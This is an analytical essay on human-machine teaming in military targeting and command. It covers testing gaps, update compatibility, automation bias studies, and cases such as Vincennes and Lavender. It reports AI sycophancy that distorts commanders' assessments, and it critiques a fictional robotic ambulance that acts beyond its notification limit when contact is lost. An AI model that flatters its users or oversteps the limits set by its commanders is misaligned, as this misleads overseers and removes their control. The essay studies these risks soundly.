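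The Pentagon division responsible for guidance on these matters had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) also reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. Its working council, where military organisations can share solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. These gaps make it more likely that when one team finds a failure, other teams won't learn of it.

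In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it first plans a purchase, test repeatedly as a design develops, and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Early testing would help with a problem Hawley saw in Patriot, where most serious evaluation came when the design was nearly finished and there was rarely time or money to change it. He also found that testers treated the crew's performance as secondary to that of the hardware and software, which makes failures of the team easy to miss.

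Access to past test results has also narrowed. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports behind a login that requires a military access card. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The concern has some merit, because an enemy who knows how a system fails can try to make it fail. Service members with a card can still read the reports, but independent engineers and the public cannot. The law requires the office to publish them online, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), and two members of Congress have demanded an explanation.

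CSET found that the Chinese defence experts who worried about their army's testing also feared that untrustworthy AI could lead its weapons to attack friendly forces. Weak testing also affects states' legal reviews of new weapons, because reviewers can only assess behaviour that somebody has observed or predicted.

### Have soldiers not always used faulty weapons?

Soldiers have always gone to war with weapons whose defects nobody had found. In an earlier Patriot case, in 1991, a battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which hit the American barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 people. Government auditors traced the miss to a software fault in the battery's control computer (The Register, 2004). Armies kept using computers, and they also accept that some shells will fall short and some rifles will jam, so it would be strange to demand perfection only from AI.

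The objection is right that unknown defects alone are no reason to reject a weapon. Software even has some advantages, since engineers can correct a fault in every copy at once, and a system that records its decisions may leave better evidence than a burst gun barrel.

Experience with older equipment offers less protection against unknown AI failures than it seems to. A rifle that works in the cold and in the heat will probably work at temperatures in between, but an image classifier gives no such assurance, because a small change in an image can change its answer. A rifle design may also stay the same for decades while soldiers learn its faults, whereas a supplier can replace an AI model before its users have learned much about it.

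The defect is also harder to notice than a jammed rifle, because a false target can look exactly like a real one on the screen. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had a working launcher, a clear symbol and no obvious sign of a fault.

Patriot's classifier used criteria written by programmers rather than machine learning, so these problems predate today's AI. British investigators could examine its criteria for an anti-radiation missile and identify them as too broad. A neural network may contain no such rule to read, so investigators may be able to reproduce an error without discovering what else would trigger it.

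## Compatibility between people, machines and military command

An operator who can't read a neural network's rules can still learn when it tends to be right or wrong. After a few weeks with an image classifier, an analyst may know that it does well with tanks in open desert and badly with trucks under trees, and will double-check the trucks. The analyst and the classifier are then compatible, because the analyst relies on it where it is accurate.

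A machine also has to be compatible with military command. An officer can give a subordinate an aim and expect sensible decisions about how to achieve it, partly because the two have trained together and the subordinate must answer for the result. It is much less clear that a machine can take such an order.

### How a better machine can make a worse team

Researchers call an operator's picture of where a machine succeeds and fails a mental model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied what happens to it when engineers replace the machine with a more accurate version. They measure compatibility as follows:

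C = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version got right)

A score of 100% means that the new version makes no new errors. Suppose the old version of a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 test images and the new one on 930, but both are right on only 850:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
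| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The updated machine is still right on 850 of the 900 images the old version got right, so compatibility is 94.4%. The other 50 account for most of its 70 errors, and they are images on which the operator had learned to trust the machine. An operator who knows the old version perfectly accepts its answer on the 900 images it gets right and checks the other 100 by hand, so no errors get through. If the operator keeps the same habits after the update, 50 errors get through, and 80 of the 100 checks are on images the machine now gets right. An operator who accepts every answer benefits from the update, because errors fall from 100 to 70.

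A score of 94.4% is also only slightly above the 93% or so that two versions with unrelated errors would score at these accuracies, and the lowest possible score is 92.2%. Anyone buying the update would need to see the score alongside both versions' accuracies. They would also want a separate count of the new errors that could kill someone, since the score weights every image equally.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on teams with a game for online workers. An AI assistant called Marvin classified boxes as defective or not. A worker who accepted Marvin's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. A worker could instead choose a perfect check, which earned nothing. Marvin began with 80% accuracy, at which accepting every answer also earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning where Marvin went wrong. It might, for example, fail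 on blue squares.

After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group of workers, the remaining errors were all on boxes that Marvin used to get wrong, such as small blue squares, and team performance improved. For another group, the new version made errors on boxes that Marvin used to get right. These teams did worse than teams that had kept the less accurate version, because the workers had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

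Workers in the game found out after every box whether they had chosen well. A targeting analyst may wait months for that information or never get it, so a crew could take far longer to notice that a new version of the software fails in new places. But an experienced imagery analyst would spot some errors from the picture alone, whereas the researchers designed the boxes so that nobody could learn to judge them unaided. An army can also brief its crews before it changes the software.

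Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates to software that predicts reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. They trained one version on 200 examples and the next on 5,000. The new version performed better every time, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. At 40%, the new version was wrong on 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. Few real updates involve such a large increase in training data, so these scores may exaggerate the problem. They still show that ordinary training does nothing to prevent the problem, because it penalises errors regardless of whether the previous version got those cases right.

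The researchers' remedy is to add a further penalty for new errors:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty for new errors

The developer chooses λ. Moderate values made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while high values reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method by fitting updates to individual users, since a change that one person never notices can disrupt another's habits. Depending on the method, the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy improved by about 10% on average or worsened by about 6%, with wide variation. The "users" in that test were groups in a dataset, with labels such as "husband" and "wife", so it provides little evidence about how real people adjust.

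A supplier could easily calculate the compatibility score by running both versions on the same images. The score would help a crew that receives a new model within 30 days of its release, as Hegseth intends. But it covers only the cases in the test, so two versions can score 100% on images without snow and still fail differently in snow.

### When a pair beats its better member

Even if an operator and a machine suit each other, pairing them may not be the best way to do the job. The pair is usually compared with a person working alone, but a harder test is to compare it with whichever of the two does better alone.

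*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, human-machine pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone, with a Hedges' g of −0.23 (the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores). Pairs did better than the person alone when the person was better than the machine, but worse than the machine alone when the machine was better. One likely reason is that somebody has to decide when to overrule the machine, and a person who is worse at the task will often overrule it when it is right.

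Most of those experiments predate generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative systems, using 1,955 results from 420 papers.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against a person alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |

If scores follow a normal curve, the 2026 figures mean that the average human-machine pair scores higher than about 70% of people working alone, but only about 36% of results from the stronger partner alone. An army that compares its new teams only with unaided staff will therefore see an improvement, and may not notice that the machine would have scored higher alone.

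These averages need careful interpretation. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include the harder comparison, and results differed greatly between experiments. The same three researchers carried out both analyses. In the second, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses agree despite covering almost entirely different experiments, which gives their findings some support.

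Human-machine pairs did better when the person and the machine handled different parts of the task. This somewhat supports Britain's rule of assigning each the work it does best, though Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory and warn that other features of those experiments could explain the result. Pairs also outperformed people working alone by a wider margin when the AI explained its answers.

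In war, a machine's higher score isn't enough reason to remove the person, although the harder comparison, read literally, would favour doing so. An experiment tests the machine only in the conditions that researchers set up, and a war will bring others. Suppose an officer's interventions add ten harmless mistakes to a thousand decisions but prevent one strike on a school. The officer and machine together would get a better result than the machine alone, despite scoring lower. This depends on the officer catching that one error, which automation bias makes less likely.

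### Cognitive fit

The compatibility score works only for tasks with a right answer, such as deciding whether an image shows a tank, and a campaign plan can't be marked that way. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that armed forces should judge AI for planning and prediction by a standard other than reliability. Pfaff, who directs strategic research at the US Army War College, accepts reliability as the test for a classifier because operators can check its answers and engineers can retrain it. But a plan's outcome doesn't settle whether the plan was good, since the best one available may still fail and one that rested on a coincidence in the data may succeed.

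He borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Puzzles have right answers, which more data can help to find, while mysteries do not. Where an enemy battalion is now is a puzzle. What its commander will do if the weather breaks is a mystery. For mysteries, Pfaff wants commanders to ask whether people, software, data and procedures together understand the situation well enough to act on it and to change course. He calls this cognitive fit, and divides it into three parts:

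- **Representational fit:** the system picks up the relevant information and presents it clearly, without overloading the staff.
- **Inferential fit:** the explanations it produces are plausible in context and do not depend on chance correlations.
- **Adaptive fit:** those explanations lead to timely decisions, and new information changes them.

Suppose software forecasts that an enemy brigade will withdraw because fuel convoys moved east before its last two withdrawals. To check representational fit, the staff would want the system to show that half the convoy reports are two days old. To check inferential fit, an officer might point out that an attack also needs fuel. Adaptive fit would be poor if the brigade began building bridges westward and the forecast stayed the same. The staff would repeat these checks in every planning cycle and watch for forecasts that increasingly diverge from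 events.

In his longer study, *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) says such systems "redistribute cognition" between people and machines. Software takes over much of the sorting and cross-checking, and people concentrate on what the results mean. The Minab case illustrates a drawback. Officers know which reports are old when they assemble a picture by hand, but when they receive it finished, they may assume that the software has checked the reports' age, as some Centcom staff did with Maven.

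Pfaff's argument for fit is persuasive about what reliability scores leave out, but the commentary does not test the method or provide a scale for scoring fit. Two staffs could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same system and have no way to settle the disagreement. The staff are also part of what they are scoring. Pfaff compares the standard of success to that of a predator, which need not catch everything it chases. That standard suits a forecast that the staff can revise the next morning, but not a strike, where a miss can harm bystanders.

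Plans also contain many puzzles with answers that can be checked, such as distances, fuel and timings. Military Strategy Magazine describes War College experiments with army staff officers in which language models lacked reliable calculation, geographical reasoning and long-term memory. Newer models may do better, but these parts of a plan still have to be correct, because a plan will fail if its trucks run out of fuel, however well the staff understood the enemy.

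### Flattery

Some AI systems tend to agree with their users, a tendency known as sycophancy. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* reports that the PLA's official newspaper has called sycophancy a "severe threat" to military operations. The newspaper warned that in command, intelligence assessment and wargaming, such systems could confirm choices a commander had already made by distorting assessments and leaving out alternatives. It expected more miscalculation, losses and collateral damage as a result.

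Suppose a commander picks the right one of two options 80% of the time, and an adviser who works independently is also right 80% of the time. They are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 ÷ 68). When they disagree, the commander has a reason to look again. If the adviser merely repeats the commander's view, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, so the commander gains no accuracy but will probably feel surer.

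Users also have trouble learning when a flattering system will fail. An analyst can learn that a classifier fails on trucks under trees, because the analyst can see the trees. A flattering system fails when its user is already mistaken, and users don't know when they are mistaken. Two officers with opposite beliefs about the same hill could ask the same system about it, get opposite answers, and each conclude that the system is reliable.

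Liu gives no figures for how often this happens in Chinese headquarters. The danger is not new, because human staffs have always included people who tell the general what he wants to hear. A general can learn who they are and ask someone else, but a headquarters that runs all its planning through one model may have no other source of advice. Staff can reduce the risk by asking the model for an assessment before telling it which option the commander prefers.

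### Mission command

Many Western armies follow mission command, in which commanders state an aim and set limits but leave the method to their subordinates. An order to hold a bridge until noon so that the brigade can cross lets a lieutenant decide where to put the guns. Because the order states its purpose, the lieutenant can look for another crossing if the bridge has already fallen when the platoon arrives. The practice began in the nineteenth-century Prussian army, which had grown too large and fast for commanders to direct with the communications of the time.

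Mission command seems to suit machines that must work when an enemy jams their radio links. *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021) reports that Australian planners expect it to be the gateway to human-machine teaming, but notes that new sensors, weapons and communications have so far tended to centralise control. In the Australian army, software that tracks friendly units has given senior officers a fuller picture and reinforced the existing hierarchy. A general who can watch every vehicle on a screen will be tempted to direct them. When American forces moved staff to distant headquarters, officers at the front received conflicting directions from several superiors.

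Neads and colleagues interviewed 17 serving officers, from major to major general, and one civilian expert. The interviews help show where officers expect trouble, but they are too few to establish what the Australian army as a whole believes, and they leave out the private soldiers who would work beside the machines.

Officers complained that digital systems had made headquarters larger, and a general described a brigade headquarters too bloated to move. On a later exercise, the army cut a brigade's forward staff from about 250 people to 75 by keeping the rest in a protected area and connecting them by network. Automation might reduce the number further. However, the connection becomes a target, and its transmissions can reveal the forward staff's position. One officer's working assumption was that a headquarters would be destroyed within ten minutes of the enemy seeing it.

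Processing the data on board the vehicles at the front would require fewer transmissions but give commanders less direct control. Under mission command, commanders are supposed to accept this, but those who have grown used to screens may not. One interviewee described a lasting belief among officers that they can't command what they can't see.

Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them from the US Army's research laboratory, describe two ways commanders can check whether subordinates have understood an order. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry it out, including the risks and what else they need. Both build trust as well as understanding. The researchers connect poor briefing with a disaster at Nasiriyah, Iraq, in 2003, when units relied on radio without meeting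 face to face and an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit by mistake.

A machine can also produce a briefing, but this is weaker evidence that it will follow the order. When a lieutenant restates an order well, the commander can assume the same person will make the decisions. In a robotic vehicle, a language model might write the summary while separate software chooses the route, so the summary could be perfect even if the route planner had dropped one of the order's limits. A commander would learn more by testing the whole system in a few awkward simulated situations.

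### From human control to human command

Diplomats and researchers have long discussed autonomous weapons in terms of "meaningful human control", which roughly means that a person understands what a system is doing and can step in. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing this idea for military purposes. Hepworth and colleagues argue that close supervision defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine, slows decisions and depends on a radio link that an enemy can attack. Under their "meaningful human command", a commander gives a machine an aim and limits, as with a human subordinate, and the machine chooses the means. The roboticist and philosopher Kate Devitt had used the phrase in 2023 for a related idea, modelled on the advance instructions that patients leave for their doctors.

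The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2* similarly proposes that people move from working inside the decision cycle to supervising across it. They would set the intent and the criteria for engagement, and machines would work within them faster than any person could. But a supervisor who can't keep up with a machine can judge only its instructions and its results.

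To see how far mission command applies to machines, Hepworth and colleagues revisit an assessment that Robert Bunker made for the Association of the United States Army in 2020:

| Principle of mission command | Does it apply to machines? Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Acceptance of risk | Yes | Yes |
| Orders that state an aim, and the intent behind them | Partly | Yes |
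| Initiative within the commander's intent | Partly | Yes, inside set bounds |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, if the commander's confidence in how the machine performs is enough |

They support the new answers with a fictional story. Enemy fire has badly wounded a soldier, and helicopters can't reach the unit. The commander sends the casualty to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle, chooses one of three routes it offers and tells it to put concealment before speed. If a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

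On the way, dust makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down, which adds 2–3% and stays within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the best detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message is delayed, and the vehicle takes the detour without waiting for a reply. The commander receives the message partway through the detour and approves, and the soldier reaches surgery.

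A good sergeant would probably have done the same, and Hepworth and colleagues present the decision as mission command working properly. But the story favours the machine, because the tree really is there, the casualty is stable, the detour is safe, and the vehicle has correctly judged which part of the order the commander would give up first. If its sensors had mistaken a shadow for a tree, the same reasoning would have needlessly lengthened a wounded soldier's journey, and no one would have been in contact with the vehicle to notice the mistake.

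The vehicle also gains freedom at the moment when nobody can supervise it. This may be the only workable rule for an ambulance, because stopping could kill the patient. For an armed machine, the limit might be the boundary of the area where it may attack, and few commanders would want that to loosen when the radio fails. An enemy who worked out the rule could jam the link to trigger it. Commanders would therefore need to say in advance which limits a machine may relax when it is cut off and which it must keep even if the mission fails. The story does not make clear which kind of limit the vehicle had, because the commander's order required only a report and a recommendation, while the narration treats 5% as the most the vehicle was allowed.

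The "yes" for shared understanding is the hardest to accept. Hepworth and colleagues concede later in the same chapter that researchers measure such understanding only in humans and have not defined it for machines. The commander in the story instead has confidence drawn from months of training and certification, which can be a sound basis for delegation. But training and certification cover only the situations that somebody thought to test, and commanders delegate because they expect unforeseen ones.

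In disciplined initiative, a human subordinate's discipline comes partly from knowing that they may have to explain a bad decision to a superior and perhaps be punished for it. Engineers can limit a machine and correct it afterwards, but the prospect of punishment can't make it more careful while it is operating.

### Whether to call the machine a teammate

The case for calling machines "teammates" is mainly about function. Neads and colleagues expect autonomous systems to become as necessary to military operations as the soldiers beside them, and in that sense "de facto team members". Hepworth and colleagues also treat robots as partners, because this directs research towards two-way communication and a shared understanding of the task. Designers who think of a machine as a tool may give little thought to what it should report back.

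Depending on a machine is a weak reason to call it a teammate, since a platoon also depends on its trucks and water supply, which nobody calls teammates. Newer machines differ in that they act on their own assessment of a situation, so soldiers have to anticipate their actions as they would a colleague's. Even so, most current systems would not meet the stricter definition of a team that Rickli and colleagues use.

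The objections concern what soldiers owe each other. Mutual trust is the only principle in the table that machines don't meet in both assessments. A soldier may rely on a vehicle to bring back a wounded friend, but the vehicle doesn't rely on the soldier for anything and has nothing of its own at risk. Hepworth and colleagues reasonably answer that one-way trust can be enough for a bounded task, as it is when people trust a parachute. That is a reason to call the machine dependable, but "teammate" also implies loyalty, which a machine can't give.

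After a machine makes a bad decision, investigators can examine its logs and engineers can change its software, but it can't accept blame, apologise or resign. If soldiers start calling this a teammate's mistake, they may stop asking which person chose the machine's settings or approved the update.

The word may also lead people to misread behaviour. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its training makes it favour the most familiar radio beacon, which he carries. Soldiers conclude that it has bonded with him and begin to treat it like a military working dog. The mistake is harmless until someone relies on it, for example by expecting the vehicle to come to the sergeant's aid when he is carrying a different beacon.

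Hepworth and colleagues propose giving robots the equivalent of a rank, to show what each is fit to do and where it stands in the flow of information. They say this is not meant to make robots seem human. But to soldiers, rank also determines who obeys whom. A label such as "cleared for unsupervised driving in daylight" would give them the same information without suggesting that a robot can give orders to lower-ranking soldiers.

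Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which American military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed the machines than in teams where machines directed the people. Cadets have little experience of either, so the finding concerns attitudes more than performance. It still suggests that soldiers' acceptance of these teams depends on who is in charge as well as on how well the machines work.

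Researchers could test part of this dispute by giving two groups of soldiers the same machine, calling it a teammate to one group and a system to the other, and counting how often each group checks the machine's work. If the first group checked less often, armies would have a good reason to drop the word "teammate" from training, even if engineers kept using it among themselves.

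## Time pressure and the tendency to accept what the machine says

How carefully soldiers check a machine's work also depends on how much time they have. In spring 2026 Hegseth assured a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, 2026). But a person's approval of a strike shows only that they agreed to it. The approval is worth more if they could have found a mistake and would have refused the strike because of it. Witnesses at a congressional hearing that September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

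### Four pressures on the person who decides

Tempo is how quickly a single decision must be made. A crew facing an incoming missile may have ten seconds to decide. If they approve the machine's recommendation in that time, it means only that they saw nothing wrong at a glance. Extra staff can do little to help, but practice beforehand can.

Volume is the number of decisions compared with the number of people available to make them, so, unlike tempo, it is a problem that more reviewers can solve. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. This is much more efficient, but it leaves far fewer people who might notice something odd. When volume is high, some approvals follow a full review and others a quick look, and the record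 may not show which.

Superiors' expectations affect whether a reviewer is willing to refuse a target. An analyst with a spare hour and a real doubt may still approve one if the commander clearly wants it hit. The analyst would have to explain a refusal to a superior straight away, whereas a wrong approval may never be discovered. *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, an article from the campaigning news outlet Common Dreams, reports that Hegseth advocates "maximum lethality" and has expressed disdain for "stupid rules of engagement". Staff can learn from such remarks what their leaders value, but the remarks don't show that any reviewer approved a strike against their own judgement.

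Fear of falling behind an enemy mainly affects the people who design the process. If they believe the other side has removed its human check, they may shorten their own or drop it. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the American military's top officers, told Lyngaas that the Pentagon's current approach is to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors". If the check is shortened, a reviewer may still have the formal right to refuse but no time to find a reason to do so.

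### A thousand nominations in a day

The number of nominated targets affects how they are reviewed. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 in 24 hours, a proper review takes 50 minutes, and 20 reviewers are at work around the clock.

- Time available: 20 × 24 = 480 hours
- Time needed: 1,000 × 50 minutes = 833 hours
- Share of targets that can get a full review: 480 ÷ 833 = 58%

The reviewers can fully check 576 targets, which leaves 424 without a full check. This estimate is generous because it assumes 20 people are at their desks 24 hours a day, which takes 60 people on eight-hour shifts. If the headquarters has only 20 reviewers in total and each works 12 hours, they can fully check 29% of the targets.

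The commander could delay the other 424 nominations. Twenty reviewers would need about 18 more hours to clear them, by which time many mobile targets would have moved. If another 1,000 arrived every day, the backlog would grow by 424 a day. Dropping the unchecked targets would prevent the backlog but leave some real threats alone.

Approving 424 of the 1,000 nominations on trust keeps the campaign on schedule. Suppose ten of the 1,000 are wrong, and a full review catches eight out of ten errors. If reviewers checked every nomination, about two wrong strikes would go ahead. If they approved 424 on trust, between five and six would.

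The commander might instead divide the time equally, giving each target 29 minutes. The log would then show 1,000 completed reviews. But if reviewers normally spend the last 20 minutes of a review comparing old and new satellite images, they would skip that comparison for every target.

It would make more sense to review the riskiest targets first, such as those near homes. This works only if the records show which targets are risky, but the record for the Minab school classified it as a military facility.

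With 35 reviewers on duty instead of 20, the headquarters could check every nomination. It would have to resist using the larger staff to approve more targets, since the software can easily supply another 500 nominations.

### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

Automation bias can affect people even when they have enough time. They may also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when the evidence favours relying on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both errors in an experiment with 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

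Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's, judging by features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

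Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and more knowledge corrects this.

That is plausible, but changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since half the advice was right. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. People changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and obscured the aircraft more, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

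Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested time pressure separately. They call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Across three studies at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, they gave 1,372 participants puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

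Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and a confident wrong one on others. In the first study, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They also felt more confident than people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

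In the second study, 228 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had no limit:

| | No time limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The last two rows cover only puzzles where people consulted the chatbot. The time limit made people worse at the puzzles, but it did not make them follow wrong advice more often. Even without the limit, they followed it about three-quarters of the time.

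The student opinion article *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the time limit roughly tripled the odds of surrendering to a faulty AI instead of overriding it. The figure comes from Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of all their studies, which gives an odds ratio of 3.19 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). The data are therefore compatible with anything from almost no effect to a very large one.

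The ratio also compares people who followed the wrong advice with people who rejected it and then solved the puzzle. Under the time limit, the share who rejected the advice and solved the puzzle fell by about 12 percentage points to 6.2%, while the share who rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points to 13.8%. Much of the change was therefore among people who resisted the AI but ran out of time to find the right answer. Failing to find the right answer matters less in target review, where someone who rejects a wrong nomination prevents the mistake without having to find a better target.

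In the third study, Shaw and Nave paid one group for correct answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Training exercises could give target reviewers similar feedback.

### How far civilians stand in for trained personnel

In 2023 Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect the public to perform differently from military personnel on the aircraft task, but their later study with Samotin found a difference. The researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

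The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0%. Because the advice was right about half the time, these percentages understate how often people followed it when it was wrong. Using a statistical model, Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in 8.3% of rounds and civilians in 18.2%.

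The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when it was still undergoing tests, while the matched civilians treated the two almost the same. This is encouraging for armies because it suggests that accurate information about testing can change how people use a system.

Kahn and colleagues classify 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the civilians' as algorithm aversion, meaning that the participant did not follow correct advice. They caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine. The number of rounds is also close to the number expected if the researchers had included every easy round with AI advice, so the figures may include many people whose first answer already matched the advice.

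The cadets' training may explain their better results, but the study can't establish this. They were better at the task from the start, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%, although the analysis adjusts for that. They also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also found a fairly low rate of automation bias, about 7%, among pathologists assessing images with AI help. They relied on the AI more under time pressure, but were often reluctant to accept a suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, even when the AI was right.

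Shaw and Nave's figure of about 75% is therefore a poor forecast for a targeting cell. Their puzzles were designed to make the wrong answer attractive, and people could ask the chatbot before thinking. In the aircraft test, everyone had to answer before seeing the advice, which may be one reason fewer people gave in. The cadets' rate is not a safe forecast either, because their survey took about 12 minutes and nobody would die if they were wrong. A reviewer in the tenth hour of a shift, with a commander waiting, might do much worse.

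### USS Vincennes and Lavender

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off only about seven minutes earlier. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

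The US Navy's investigation supports the slightly narrower claim that crew members who expected an attack misread the machine more than they refused to trust it. Aegis's recorded data showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and linked it to a military code. They needed to check the altitude again, and telling them to be more sceptical of Aegis would not have helped.

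The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 made the opposite mistake by accepting a false classification from their computer. Both crews had very little time and believed they were under attack. Time pressure may therefore push people towards what they already expect, whether or not it matches the machine's report.

Lavender is an Israeli system that became controversial during the war in Gaza. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who described it as an AI system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The officers reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If both figures were correct, about 3,700 people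 were on the list by mistake.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues think the account of decisions made in seconds was probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

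These accounts imply different faults. If reviewers had 20 seconds because there were too many names, more staff or fewer names would have helped. If commanders had decided that a certain error rate was acceptable, reviewers who followed that rule weren't showing automation bias. Training them to question the machine would have changed little unless they also had the authority to apply a stricter standard. Similarly, when senior officers set procedures telling personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to those officers.

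### What Ukraine adds

In Ukraine, the number of possible targets is easier to document than the quality of the checks on them. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, reports that a Ukrainian AI platform called Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about 71 an hour, in video from drones and cameras. People still validate the targets and decide which ones deserve scarce munitions, and Ukrainian officials describe Avengers as a filter for human judgement, not a replacement for it.

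If each check took a hypothetical 50 minutes, checking 12,000 detections a week would take 10,000 hours, or about 60 reviewers on duty at all times. The real need is probably much smaller, because many detections never lead to a strike and a tank in an open field takes less checking than a building in a town. The article raises the question of when validation by exhausted staff stops being real validation, and it is good evidence that reviewers are under pressure. But it doesn't show how that pressure affects decisions, because it gives no figures for how long Ukrainian reviewers spend on a target or how often they are wrong.

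Staff shortages probably make the pressure worse. According to the same article, one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, and frontline units have only 50–60% of their authorised strength. A unit that short of people will find it hard to spare anyone to check the machine's output. It also has a strong reason to automate, because each task given to a machine may keep a soldier away from the front.

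### When a check costs lives

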